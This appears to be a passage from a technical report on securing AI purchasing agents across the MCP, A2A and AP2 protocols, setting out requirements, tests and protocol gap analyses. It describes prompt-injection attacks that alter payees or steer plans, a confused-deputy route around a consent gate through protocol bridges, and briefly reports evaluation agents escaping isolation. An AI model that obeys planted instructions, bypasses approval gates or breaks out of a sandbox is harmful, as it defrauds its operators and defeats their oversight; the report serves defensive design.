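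A sentence on a web page that asks for a service contract cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives the page. The sentence might still change a value, such as the payee's account number. The software would then detect that the number came from a web page and block the payment, under a rule that account numbers must come from the company's supplier records.

The records follow data through calculations. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

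- sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the company and supplier A may read one quote, and the company and supplier B may read another. A comparison of the two quotes has both suppliers as sources, but only the company may read it. The software will therefore block sending the comparison to either supplier, whatever the model has written in the message.

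This protection makes agents somewhat less capable. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that includes planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It has trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "do what this email asks". It also cannot detect a false value that breaks no rule, so if a web page lists the wrong pressure rating, CaMeL will choose the wrong pump.

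*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system whose model plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES labels every tool result for trust and secrecy, and it can store an untrusted result where the planning model cannot read it. If the next step depends on something in that result, a separate model reads it and answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a planted instruction, although an attacker might still influence which answer the model gives.

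This kind of defence reduces performance more when an agent has to look at a screen to decide what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues required a model to plan every possible branch before it saw any untrusted content. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks, and attackers could still steer an agent towards the wrong branch of a valid plan. The defence is much better suited to buying a pump through tools with fixed inputs than through unfamiliar websites.

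A developer can attach these labels within one application without a standard, but the protocol has to carry them between companies. MCP's existing annotations describe a tool, not an individual result, so they can't distinguish a trusted manufacturer's data sheet from a stranger's forum post when one search returns both. GitHub and OpenAI employees have co-written a draft proposal for labels on trust and sensitivity. According to Model Context Protocol, the group considering such proposals has not yet decided whether results should have annotations at all.

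Even with a standard, a malicious search tool could label its own results as trustworthy, so the company could not rely on that label. The gateway should mark everything from outside as untrusted unless the company has decided otherwise. It can accept a sender's label that makes the rules stricter, such as one that marks a quote as confidential.

A simpler version treats the whole session as untrusted once the agent has read anything from outside, and requires approval before any later message leaves the company. The purchasing agent's session would become untrusted when it read its first search result, so the manager would have to approve every later message to a supplier. Labelling individual values avoids most of these approval requests.

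MCP already lets a tool restrict its replies by publishing an output format, to which its structured results must then conform. If the format defines the price as a number, nobody can hide a sentence in that field. Fields that contain free text, such as a product name, remain risky. MCP also recommends that servers send the same result as plain text for older clients. The agent application should check the structured version, discard the text copy, and keep free-text fields away from the model that plans the purchase.

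### Requirements for the search and payment tools

The search tool needs limits on where queries go, what they contain and how many there are. The company's gateway can enforce all three:

> **ISO-1.** The company's gateway MUST send search requests only to `search.example`, over a connection on which it has verified that server's identity. It MUST reject any request that contains a field other than part type, pressure and voltage, or a value not on the company's list for that field. It MUST NOT attach any credential except the one issued for the search tool, and MUST NOT send more than 40 search requests for one task. If the gateway cannot complete a check, it MUST NOT send the request.

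Even with these limits, a query reveals that the company needs a pump of a certain type. This is unavoidable because the tool can't find a suitable pump without that information. The fixed fields also make unusual searches impossible, so the company needs a way for a person to approve a free-text query.

The settlement agent at the accounting firm is the only agent that should reach the payment tool. It has opened an invoice from outside, so its own connections need a limit as well:

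> **ISO-2.** The accounting firm's gateway MUST allow only the settlement agent to send requests to the payment provider's tool. It MUST block every connection that the settlement agent opens, except those to that tool and the company's approval service. If the gateway cannot identify the sender or the destination, it MUST block the connection.

A spending quota limits the loss if all the other checks fail. The approval service already keeps each purchase within the manager's limit. The payment provider can enforce a separate daily limit, such as €10,000, on the company's total spending.

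Simultaneous actions make spending limits harder to enforce. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it, and the flight is non-refundable. Two simultaneous payments could exceed a daily limit in the same way, so the provider has to reserve the money before it pays.

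> **QUOTA-1.** Before making a payment, the payment provider's tool MUST, in one indivisible operation, check that the payment would not raise the customer's total for the day above €10,000 and add the amount to that total. It MUST count requests with the same idempotency key only once. It MUST NOT subtract the amount unless it has established that the payment failed. If the payment would exceed the limit, or the tool cannot read or update the total, it MUST NOT pay and MUST return an error that identifies the cause.

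Under the rule about subtraction, a payment whose outcome is unknown stays in the total until the bank confirms what happened.

All three requirements block the action when a check is unavailable. This could delay an urgent repair, so the company should have a manual way to pay, such as having finance staff use the bank's website. The agents must not have access to it.

For the data-sheet reader, the company controls the whole environment and can be stricter:

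> **ISO-3.** The company's server MUST run the data-sheet reader in a sandbox that gives it read access to one PDF, write access to one empty folder, no network connection and no credentials. The server MUST stop the reader after 30 seconds and MUST delete the sandbox after each call. If the server cannot create the sandbox, it MUST NOT run the reader.

These rules should be tested with calls that try to break them, because the real tools, working as intended, would never try to leave the sandbox. The tester should replace the reader with a program that tries to open a marked file in another folder, contact a test server, search the environment for passwords and run for a full minute. To test ISO-1, the tester can send the gateway a query with an extra field, a 41st query and a redirect to another host. For QUOTA-1, two payments that together exceed the limit should arrive at the same moment,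 and exactly one should succeed. Each test should also include an ordinary request that must succeed, because a gateway that blocks everything would pass any test that checks only for refusals.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes a tool, a sandbox setting or the list of destinations. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August investigation by the evaluator METR. The tester should therefore look for undocumented routes, such as a shared folder, a log that two agents can both write to, or a software-update server that the proxy allows by default.

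## Checking the requirements against existing protocols

The purchasing agent now has 21 requirements. MCP, A2A and AP2 already satisfy some of them, at least in part, but the rest need something that none of the three provides. The company has to find out which are which before it signs contracts with its partners, because a payment provider that advertises support for A2A promises only what the A2A specification requires.

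### Four marks and a test for each

To check a protocol, we take one requirement and one dated version of the protocol, and ask whether a partner that does only the minimum the text requires would pass the requirement's test.

| Mark | When it applies | What the writer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Met | A partner that does only what the text says it MUST do would pass. | Cite the clause. |
| Optional | The partner passes only if it also follows a SHOULD or a MAY, or adds an extension. | Make the option compulsory in the use case. |
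| Absent | A partner could follow every line, options included, and still fail. | Use another standard, or agree on a format with the partner. |
| Outside the protocol | One party can pass without any new information from another. | Build it into that party's software. |

Each mark needs a protocol version and a clause. For "absent", the writer should cite the closest clause, because a reviewer can check a cited clause quickly but cannot check a bare claim that nothing exists.

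GATE-2, for example, requires a signed approval that matches the payment before the payment tool can pay. MCP recommends that a server protect its question against changes, but the client's answer has no signature. MCP is therefore marked "absent" rather than "optional" for this requirement.

Readers can also easily miss the condition attached to a MUST. An MCP tool must reject tokens issued for another service, but only if it uses MCP's authorisation rules, which are optional.

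### The purchasing agent against MCP, A2A and AP2

Nine of the 21 requirements are outside the protocol: GATE-1, GATE-3, SRC-2, IDEM-1, TOOL-1, QUOTA-1 and the three ISO requirements. A single organisation can meet each of these with what it already has. The other twelve depend on information from somebody else.

The table checks those twelve requirements against the July 2026 version of MCP, version 1.0.0 of A2A and version 0.2 of AP2. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in most of the A2A clauses cited in the table. The AP2 column largely follows Aviv and colleagues' account of version 0.2.

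| Requirement | MCP | A2A | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAY-1, in part: the credential works only at this provider | Optional. The rule applies only if the tool uses *Authorization*. | Optional. An agent may ask for OAuth or a plain API key (§7). | Met. The processor checks that the credential fits the order. |
| PAY-1 and GATE-2: a signed approval matches the payment | Absent. The answer has no signature (*Multi Round-Trip Requests*). | Absent. Others decide what an approval covers (§7.6). | Met. Both mandates contain a hash of the signed order. |
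| DEL-1: an agent passes on no more than it has | Absent. The rules cover one client and one tool (*Authorization*). | Absent. No field describes delegated authority (§7). | Absent. A mandate cannot pass to another agent. |
| DEL-2: the provider can identify the customer and the agent | Absent. A token need not name the acting agent (*Authorization*). | Absent. Identity belongs to each connection (§7). | Met if the user is absent. The open mandate contains the agent's key. |
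| REV-1: payments stop 60 seconds after a withdrawal | Absent. There is no deadline (*Authorization*). | Absent. A data stream can outlast a withdrawn permission (§3.2.3, §7.4). | Absent. Verifiers check a mandate's expiry, not its withdrawal. |
| INT-1: the buyer signs the order | Absent. Core messages have no signature. | Absent. Signing covers only the Agent Card (§8.4). | Met for the order, through the Checkout Mandate. |
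| RPL-1, IDEM-2 and USE-1: a repeat has no second effect | Absent. There is no idempotency key (*Key Changes*). | Optional. An agent may use message identifiers to detect duplicates (§3.3.1). | Met for mandates. Verifiers reject used ones. |
| REC-1: a signed chain shows every hop | Absent. | Absent. No field records the chain (§7). | Absent beyond one agent. |
| REC-2: the provider signs the result | Absent. | Absent. | Met. The Payment Receipt refers to its mandate. |
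| SRC-1: a search result identifies its source | Absent. There is no standard field for evidence. | Absent. There is no standard field for evidence. | Outside. AP2 begins with the order. |

AP2 has all the "met" marks, but they hold only if the purchasing agent pays for the pump itself, because it cannot pass a mandate to the accounting firm's settlement agent. The company can either let the purchasing agent pay, or keep the settlement agent and use OAuth's token exchange with the signed approval from GATE-2.

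A requirement marked "absent" does not always indicate a defect in the protocol. The draft by Reddy and colleagues requires sessions that survive a broken connection (B1-6), but MCP's maintainers removed sessions deliberately. The writer has to decide whether the use case needs a session or only needs the task to continue. An identifier in each request can let the task continue without a session.

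### Broken rules and missing rules

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) proposes a way to distinguish cases where software ignores a sound rule in the protocol from cases where the protocol has no rule. It examines MCP, A2A, ANP, and two different protocols that share the abbreviation ACP.

Each protocol was measured against 11 principles. Eight concern security: verifiable identity, proof of advertised capabilities, delegated authority that never widens, protection of the agent's instructions, explicit consent, complete records, safe behaviour after errors, and withdrawal of credentials. The other three require a complete message format, a defined session lifecycle, and continued safety when a developer combines the protocol with another.

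Zheng and Zhang first extracted the rules from each specification and noted whether each was a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY. For MCP, this produced 37 rules from eight documents. They then turned the rules into models in TLA+, a formal language for describing the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A program called a model checker tries every reachable state of such a model and reports any path that breaks a principle. The principle on withdrawal, for instance, becomes

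session closed ⇒ credentials revoked

and the checker looks for a closed session whose credentials still work. Across the 55 combinations of protocol and principle, it found 33 violations.

Zheng and Zhang sort violations by what the specification says on the point.

| Class | The specification's position | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated | MUST | MCP servers must sanitise tool outputs, but the reference software did not. | Developers of the software |
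| Recommended | SHOULD | MCP servers should enforce the expiry of tokens. | Developers, or maintainers who turn it into a MUST |
| Hardening | Silent | A2A sets no limit on what an agent may delegate. | Maintainers of the protocol |
| Completeness | A whole layer is missing or vague | ANP barely describes how a session ends. | Maintainers of the protocol |

Only the "mandated" class contains broken rules, and a supplier can fairly reject a company's bug report about a rule that does not exist. Because software can break a rule that the protocol does contain, a "met" in the table above describes only the protocol's text. The company still has to run the requirement's test against the supplier's software.

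The total of 33 is less informative than the classes, since Zheng and Zhang give examples of each class but not the full grid. Some of their principles also become weak when written as formulas. For example, the principle on records requires at least as many log entries as messages, which blank entries would satisfy. The MUST in their main example is nearly impossible to test, because a planted instruction is ordinary text and nobody can say exactly when a server has "sanitised" a product description.

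The models in *AgentRFC* are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. This doesn't invalidate the violations found in them, but a principle that holds in a small model might fail in a larger system. *AgentRFC* also reports that 42 tests on real software confirmed violations, but it describes that testing as still under way and withholds the details until the affected developers have had time to respond. For now, the paper provides good evidence about the wording of the specifications but weak evidence about products.

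### What MCP's July version changed

*AgentRFC* lists the November 2024 version of MCP in its references but also cites authorisation rules that MCP gained only in March 2025, so its findings draw on more than one version. These findings all predate July 2026, and a company that copied them into its table today would get several entries wrong.

| Finding about MCP | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
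| Sessions have no defined end, and credentials outlive them. | The finding no longer applies as worded, because the sessions are gone. A token can still outlive its task, which is why REV-1 is necessary. |
| Consent is only a recommendation. | Partly answered. Servers have a standard way to ask, but the client application still supplies the answer. |
| One server can forward a client's credentials to the next. | Answered on paper. MCP's rules forbid it. |
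| Nothing proves that a tool's description is honest. | Open. TOOL-1 detects changes but not an original lie. |
| Servers need not keep records. | Open. The July version also deprecates MCP's logging feature. |

A problem that the July version addresses can return if the client and server are not both using that version. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds MCP Specification 2026-07-28 support* (2026) describes a widely available toolkit in which the client first checks whether the server supports the new version. If the server doesn't, the client continues on the same connection with the old opening handshake, and the developer does not have to configure anything. Cloudflare has not set a date for removing its older server component.

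This is sensible engineering for catalogue searches. For a payment, it means that the company may have checked one version and be using another. The use case should prevent that:

> **VER-1.** The company's gateway MUST send orders, payments and approvals only over the protocol versions that the company has agreed with the recipient. If the recipient offers only another version, the gateway MUST NOT send the message and MUST report the mismatch.

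A tester can connect the gateway to a server that supports only an older version. A search may go through, but an order must not.

### Weaknesses that full compliance leaves open

Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks on A2A that remain possible when every party follows each MUST and SHOULD in the specification and switches on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards. Any such attack reveals a gap in the specification, which is marked "absent".

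They used AI models to turn the specification into a state machine, a map of the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to the next. The work had three stages:

1. One pass extracted definitions and another extracted rules. After merging and checking, this gave 929 statements. Only 283 of them described a state or a change of state.
2. From those, the software built a separate map for each of six phases, from discovery to the end of a task. It then joined the maps and removed duplicates, leaving 37 states and 76 transitions.
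3. An AI model searched the map for missing safeguards. Another step tried to refute each candidate by finding a rule that would block it.

Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the automatic check accepted 16. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand, confirming 11, removing one duplicate and rejecting four because existing rules already prevented the attack. The precision is therefore 11 out of 15, or 73.3%.

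Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of real weaknesses found), and with that precision, the score implies a recall of 100%. Nobody knows how many weaknesses A2A has in total, so recall here can only mean that the automatic check discarded no genuine candidate. For comparison, they gave an AI model the specification without the map. It proposed nine attacks, and existing rules or other checks ruled out all nine. A company that asks a chatbot to find gaps in a protocol should expect similar false findings and require it to cite a clause of the specification for every claim.

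The table lists the 11 weaknesses in general terms, with the requirement that deals with each in the pump purchase.

| Weakness | A2A clauses | Requirement for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody verifies the skills an agent advertises. | §4.4.5, §8.4 | None. The company approves suppliers itself. |
| The rules do not settle which keys to trust for a signed card. | §8.4 | INT-1, through registered keys |
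| One client can enter another's conversation. | §3.4.1, §3.4.3 | None so far |
| Updates can continue after a permission ends. | §3.2.3, §7.4 | REV-1, for payments only |
| Nothing protects a result that arrives in pieces. | §3.1.6, §4.2.2 | REC-2, for payment results only |
| Conditions can change between a check and the action. | §3.1.1, §4.1 | USE-1 and QUOTA-1 |
| An agent may send notices to an address nobody has verified. | §13.2 | An outbound proxy |
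| A request for authorisation can widen an agent's authority. | §7.6.1, §7.6.2 | DEL-1 and GATE-2 |
| The original principal's identity disappears along the chain. | §7, §7.6.2 | DEL-2 and REC-1 |
| Agents can wait for one another in a circle. | §4.1.3, §7.6.2 | None so far |
| A paused task can wait for ever. | §4.1.3 | GATE-1, at the approval service only |

Lost identity is the problem most relevant to the pump example. Under A2A, each agent authenticates its caller, but the messages don't identify the user. Suppose the settlement agent delegates to a further agent, which pauses and asks for a credential. The request passes back through the accounting firm and the purchasing agent to the manager. It appears to come from her own agent, and nothing shows her who started it. If she supplies a credential, a dishonest agent in the middle can keep it and use it later. A2A's rule on protecting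 such credentials (§7.6.3) doesn't help, because nobody in the chain knows which agent the credential is for.

The proposed fix is a signed token that identifies the originator and every agent in the chain. A2A would require this token in each authorisation request, and the resulting credential would work only at one service and with one agent's key. The company can already build this from token exchange and DPoP, but each of its partners would have to support the same arrangement.

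The weakness in conversations is new to the pump purchase. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, so that an agent can remember what the two sides have already discussed. A task belongs to the client that created it, but a context has no owner. A competitor that learned the identifier of the company's negotiation could start its own task in it. The supplier's agent might then answer using what the company had said about its needs, and the competitor's messages could distort the company's later quotes. MCP already forbids servers to treat possession of an identifier as proof of identity. Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to link each context to its creator and to admit others only with the owner's permission. Until then, the company can ask its suppliers for the same thing:

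> **CTX-1.** When the supplier's agent receives a message with an existing context identifier, it MUST verify that the sender created the context or has the creator's permission to use it. If the check fails or the agent cannot complete it, the agent MUST reject the message and MUST NOT use anything from that context in its reply.

A tester needs two customer accounts. The tester sends a message from the second account using the first account's identifier, and the reply should be an error that reveals nothing about the earlier conversation.

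To address missing timeouts, every agent that can pause a task should give it an expiry time, after which the agent ends the task and reports it as unresolved. GATE-1 ends the manager's question at 14:00, but if the error gets lost on its way back, the settlement agent's task can stay paused indefinitely and block the purchase. An expiry time also frees agents that are waiting on one another in a circle, though checking the chain for loops would catch the problem sooner.

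Lotfi and colleagues used separate formal models to confirm three of the 11 weaknesses: unverified skills, unowned contexts and lost identity. In each model, the attack worked against A2A's existing protections and failed once the researchers added the repair. They reported the context and identity problems to A2A's maintainers, who have responded and are working on them. The researchers count anything that the specification vaguely leaves to developers as a gap. A2A's maintainers could object to the resulting count, but the convention is right for a company filling in a table, because the company cannot rely on a safeguard that a supplier may not have built.

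### What a valid mandate can hide

AP2 did best in the table, but it still has weaknesses. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues analysed version 0.2 and identified 48 threats in five families. They assumed that the cryptography is sound and that developers follow all of AP2's rules on signatures and formats. They divided a purchase into five phases and distinguished five kinds of deployment, such as a marketplace that sells on behalf of several sellers, or a buyer and a seller who share one MCP server.

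| Family | Threats | What goes wrong | Examples of the proposed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 10 | The mandate is valid but differs from what the user wanted. | Fixed rules outside the model compare the limits with the request, and the screen shows the exact maximum. |
| Authority | 9 | A verifier credits an action to the wrong party. | The caller signs its identity, role and transaction in every tool call. |
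| Trusted components | 13 | An agent runs or contacts something it should not trust. | The agent accepts each tool name from one server only, and never falls back to an older version. |
| Transaction state | 9 | The payment no longer fits the conditions that the user approved. | Verifiers reject a payment unless an authorised source has signed its risk data. |
| Accountability | 7 | The records do not identify who was responsible. | A shared payment service labels and separates each customer's data. |

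In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most $50 and will be absent when the agent buys it. The seller's terms describe a higher ceiling as normal headroom, and the AI agent that should have objected has been given looser instructions. The user signs a limit of $80 with no restriction on who receives the money, and every later signature is correct. In the pump example, the approval service should compare the ceiling in an open mandate with the manager's €2,000 limit and refuse a higher one before she sees it, because she may well accept a plausible explanation.

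Another demonstration tricks the agent into using version 0.1 of AP2. Earlier researchers had shown that mandates in that version could be reused or attached to another transaction, and version 0.2 added defences. An agent that quietly falls back to version 0.1 loses those defences, so VER-1 is as important for AP2 as for MCP.

Aviv and colleagues scored each threat by averaging a conventional severity score with a score for features of AI agents, such as autonomy and memory, and multiplying by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations rather than real incidents. Eight threats reached the "high" band, which starts at 7.0. Replay of a mandate did not. With one agent on each side, its conventional severity is 8.9 and its agent score 4.0, so

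(8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.3

The average lowers the score of a serious attack because the attack hardly depends on AI. A payment provider should also check the conventional score, since a customer who pays twice loses the same amount whether or not an AI model was involved.

The scores are at least reproducible. Eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original. An automatic tool for general threat modelling, which had not seen the catalogue, found 32 of its 48 threats and none outside it. The tool missed more than half of the accountability threats, so a company that relies on a standard security checklist will probably have gaps there. No public AP2 deployment existed, so the researchers built their own systems to attack. They showed that the attacks are possible under the stated conditions, but not how many real systems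 will meet those conditions.

### How a consent gate disappears between protocols

A company rarely uses only one protocol. Its gateway may act as a bridge between protocols, for example by turning an A2A request into an MCP call. Zheng and Zhang modelled five such combinations and checked 21 properties that ought to hold across them. Twenty failed, and the one that held concerned the separation between organisations that delegate to one another. All five properties checked for one tool server behind another failed, and Zheng and Zhang describe this as the most widely deployed combination.

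Violations of 20 out of 21 properties are less serious than they sound. Zheng and Zhang chose the properties, and no protocol they examined has security rules for bridges, so the models contained little that could have prevented a violation. The result shows that the specifications lack these rules and that bridge operators have to supply them.

Suppose the company wants the manager's approval before anyone sends drawings of the pump room to a supplier. The drawings are in a file service, which an agent can reach through an MCP tool called `share_drawing`. The consent gate could vanish like this:

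1. The gateway blocks every MCP call to `share_drawing` until the manager approves it.
2. A supplier's message leads the purchasing agent to write to the company's document agent over A2A, asking it to send the supplier whatever it needs to check the fit.
3. An A2A message has no field for the operation. The gateway finds nothing on its list and lets the message through.
4. The document agent has its own access to the file service, which does not go through the gate. It sends the drawings.

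The document agent became a confused deputy even though both protocols worked as specified. The same route would not work for the payment, because GATE-2 makes the payment provider's tool require a signed approval however the request arrives. The best fix is therefore to have the file service check for an approval too. Where that is impossible, the bridge must preserve the first protocol's requirements.

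> **BRIDGE-1.** Before forwarding a request from one protocol to another, the company's gateway MUST verify that the new message contains, unchanged, every approval, principal's identity, limit, expiry time and idempotency key in the original. If the receiving protocol has no agreed field for one of these, or the gateway cannot complete the check, the gateway MUST NOT forward the request and MUST return a translation error.

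> **BRIDGE-2.** The company's gateway MUST keep a single list of operations that need approval and apply it to every protocol and every agent. If the gateway cannot determine which operation a message requests, it MUST block the message until an authorised approver allows it.

BRIDGE-1 works only if the approval is signed separately from the message that carries it, because the bridge writes a new message that the sender's original signature doesn't cover. The bridge should also add its own signed record to the chain in REC-1, with hashes of the request it received and the one it sent. Otherwise the bridge's work appears in neither protocol's records, which is another of the gaps in Zheng and Zhang's models.

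If agents write to one another in free text, the gateway will often be unable to identify the operation, and BRIDGE-2 will then send the manager so many questions that she soon stops reading them. The company can avoid most of these questions by limiting what such agents can access. For example, a document agent that cannot access the drawings can accept any request for data sheets without a gate.

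To check both rules, a tester requests the same gated operation by every available route without an approval. Each attempt should fail. The tester then sends a valid approval through the bridge and checks that it arrives unchanged. Repeating this with a protocol that has no field for the approval should produce the translation error.

### The draft by Reddy and colleagues against the four kinds

A company could also start from an existing list of requirements and check whether that list is complete. Sorted into the four kinds that Schott and colleagues name, the 45 requirements in version 02 of the draft by Reddy and colleagues look like this:

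| Kind | Requirements | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and consent | CMN-4, CMN-8 to CMN-10, A1-9, B2-2 to B2-6, B3-1 to B3-4, B3-11, B3-12 | A deadline for withdrawal, and an approver outside the chain of agents |
| Provenance and citation | B3-10 | Any duty to identify the source of a reported fact |
| Integrity and replay | CMN-3, CMN-7, B3-8 | Any rule against replay |
| Isolation of tool calls | A1-7 and B5-1, indirectly | A limit on what a tool call can reach |

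Sixteen of the 45 concern authority and consent, and this part of the draft is strong. It also addresses three of the weaknesses in A2A: B3-2 preserves the originator's identity, B3-11 detects circular delegation, and B2-4 sets a timeout on authorisation requests. The draft has no counterpart to CTX-1. B5-1 defines an error for a failed translation between protocols, but the draft does not require a bridge to preserve an approval when the translation succeeds.

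Some of these omissions may stem from Reddy and colleagues' statement in the draft that crossing from one organisation to another adds no protocol requirements beyond authentication and authorisation. The pump purchase suggests that it does add others. The company needs sources from another firm's search tool, a signed result from the payment provider and an idempotency key that the provider recognises, none of which concerns identity or permission.

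The draft also leaves much of its work to other groups. Sixteen requirements, including all of B3-10, are left to the IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups. For auditing, the draft points to existing W3C standards and the proposed AUDIT work, for which the IETF had already declined a session in July.

### Who could fill the gaps

No single body is responsible for agent protocols. The table builds on the division of work in the IETF slides from July 2026.

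| Body | Gaps it could fill | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth group, IETF | DEL-1, DEL-2, REV-1, and a standard form for approvals | An existing group, with competing proposals for agents |
| WIMSE group, IETF | The identity of each running agent | An existing group |
| agentproto, IETF | Context that passes between agents, and perhaps rules for bridges | A proposal for a new group |
| Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | An idempotency key and signed answers in MCP | Governs MCP |
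| A2A project, Linux Foundation | Ownership of contexts, timeouts and identity across hops | Working on two of the reported weaknesses |
| FIDO Alliance | Mandates that pass between agents | Responsible for AP2 |
| NIST, the US standards institute | Baseline requirements across all of these | Collecting evidence |

The projects that own the protocols can act fastest. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) scheduled a session on conformance testing for MCP at its April conference. Companies need such tests to check that a requirement met in the protocol's text is also met in a supplier's software. But neither MCP's maintainers nor A2A's can decide alone what happens when a request crosses from one protocol to the other.

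At the IETF's meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, the chairs of the session on the proposed agentproto group asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results are recorded in the IETF minutes and are not binding.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
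| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Dozens of people must have voted both for a group with this charter and against the charter's scope. They seem to have wanted the work to start and expected to change the text later. The last two rows are less encouraging, since more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle sessions and context at scale, would rebuild on a new IETF layer. Dapeng Liu saw some willingness to cooperate because somebody from MCP had proposed a change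 to the charter.

Even if agentproto succeeds, other groups would have to close most of the pump's gaps, because questions of authority would stay with the OAuth group. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that OAuth and WIMSE deal with credentials that expire, whereas an auditor may need to know years later who owned an agent. He asked whether anyone would take on the permanent link between an agent and its owner, and the minutes record no answer.

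After the meeting, the organisers were to set up a new mailing list and revise the scope there. The IETF met again in San Francisco in the week of 16 November 2026. No decision on agentproto from that week could be found as of 5 December, so anyone planning around the group can check the Datatracker for its current charter and status.

NIST is at an earlier stage. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that most respondents wanted to extend existing standards, while others wanted to replace them. NIST wants to begin with baseline requirements for distinguishing agents from people and for establishing who delegated what to them. It also plans to look at credentials that an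 agent receives only when it needs them, and Galluzzo warned against policies that exhaust people with requests for consent. These plans cover authority and consent well but, like the draft by Reddy and colleagues, they include much less so far on replay, citations and tool isolation.
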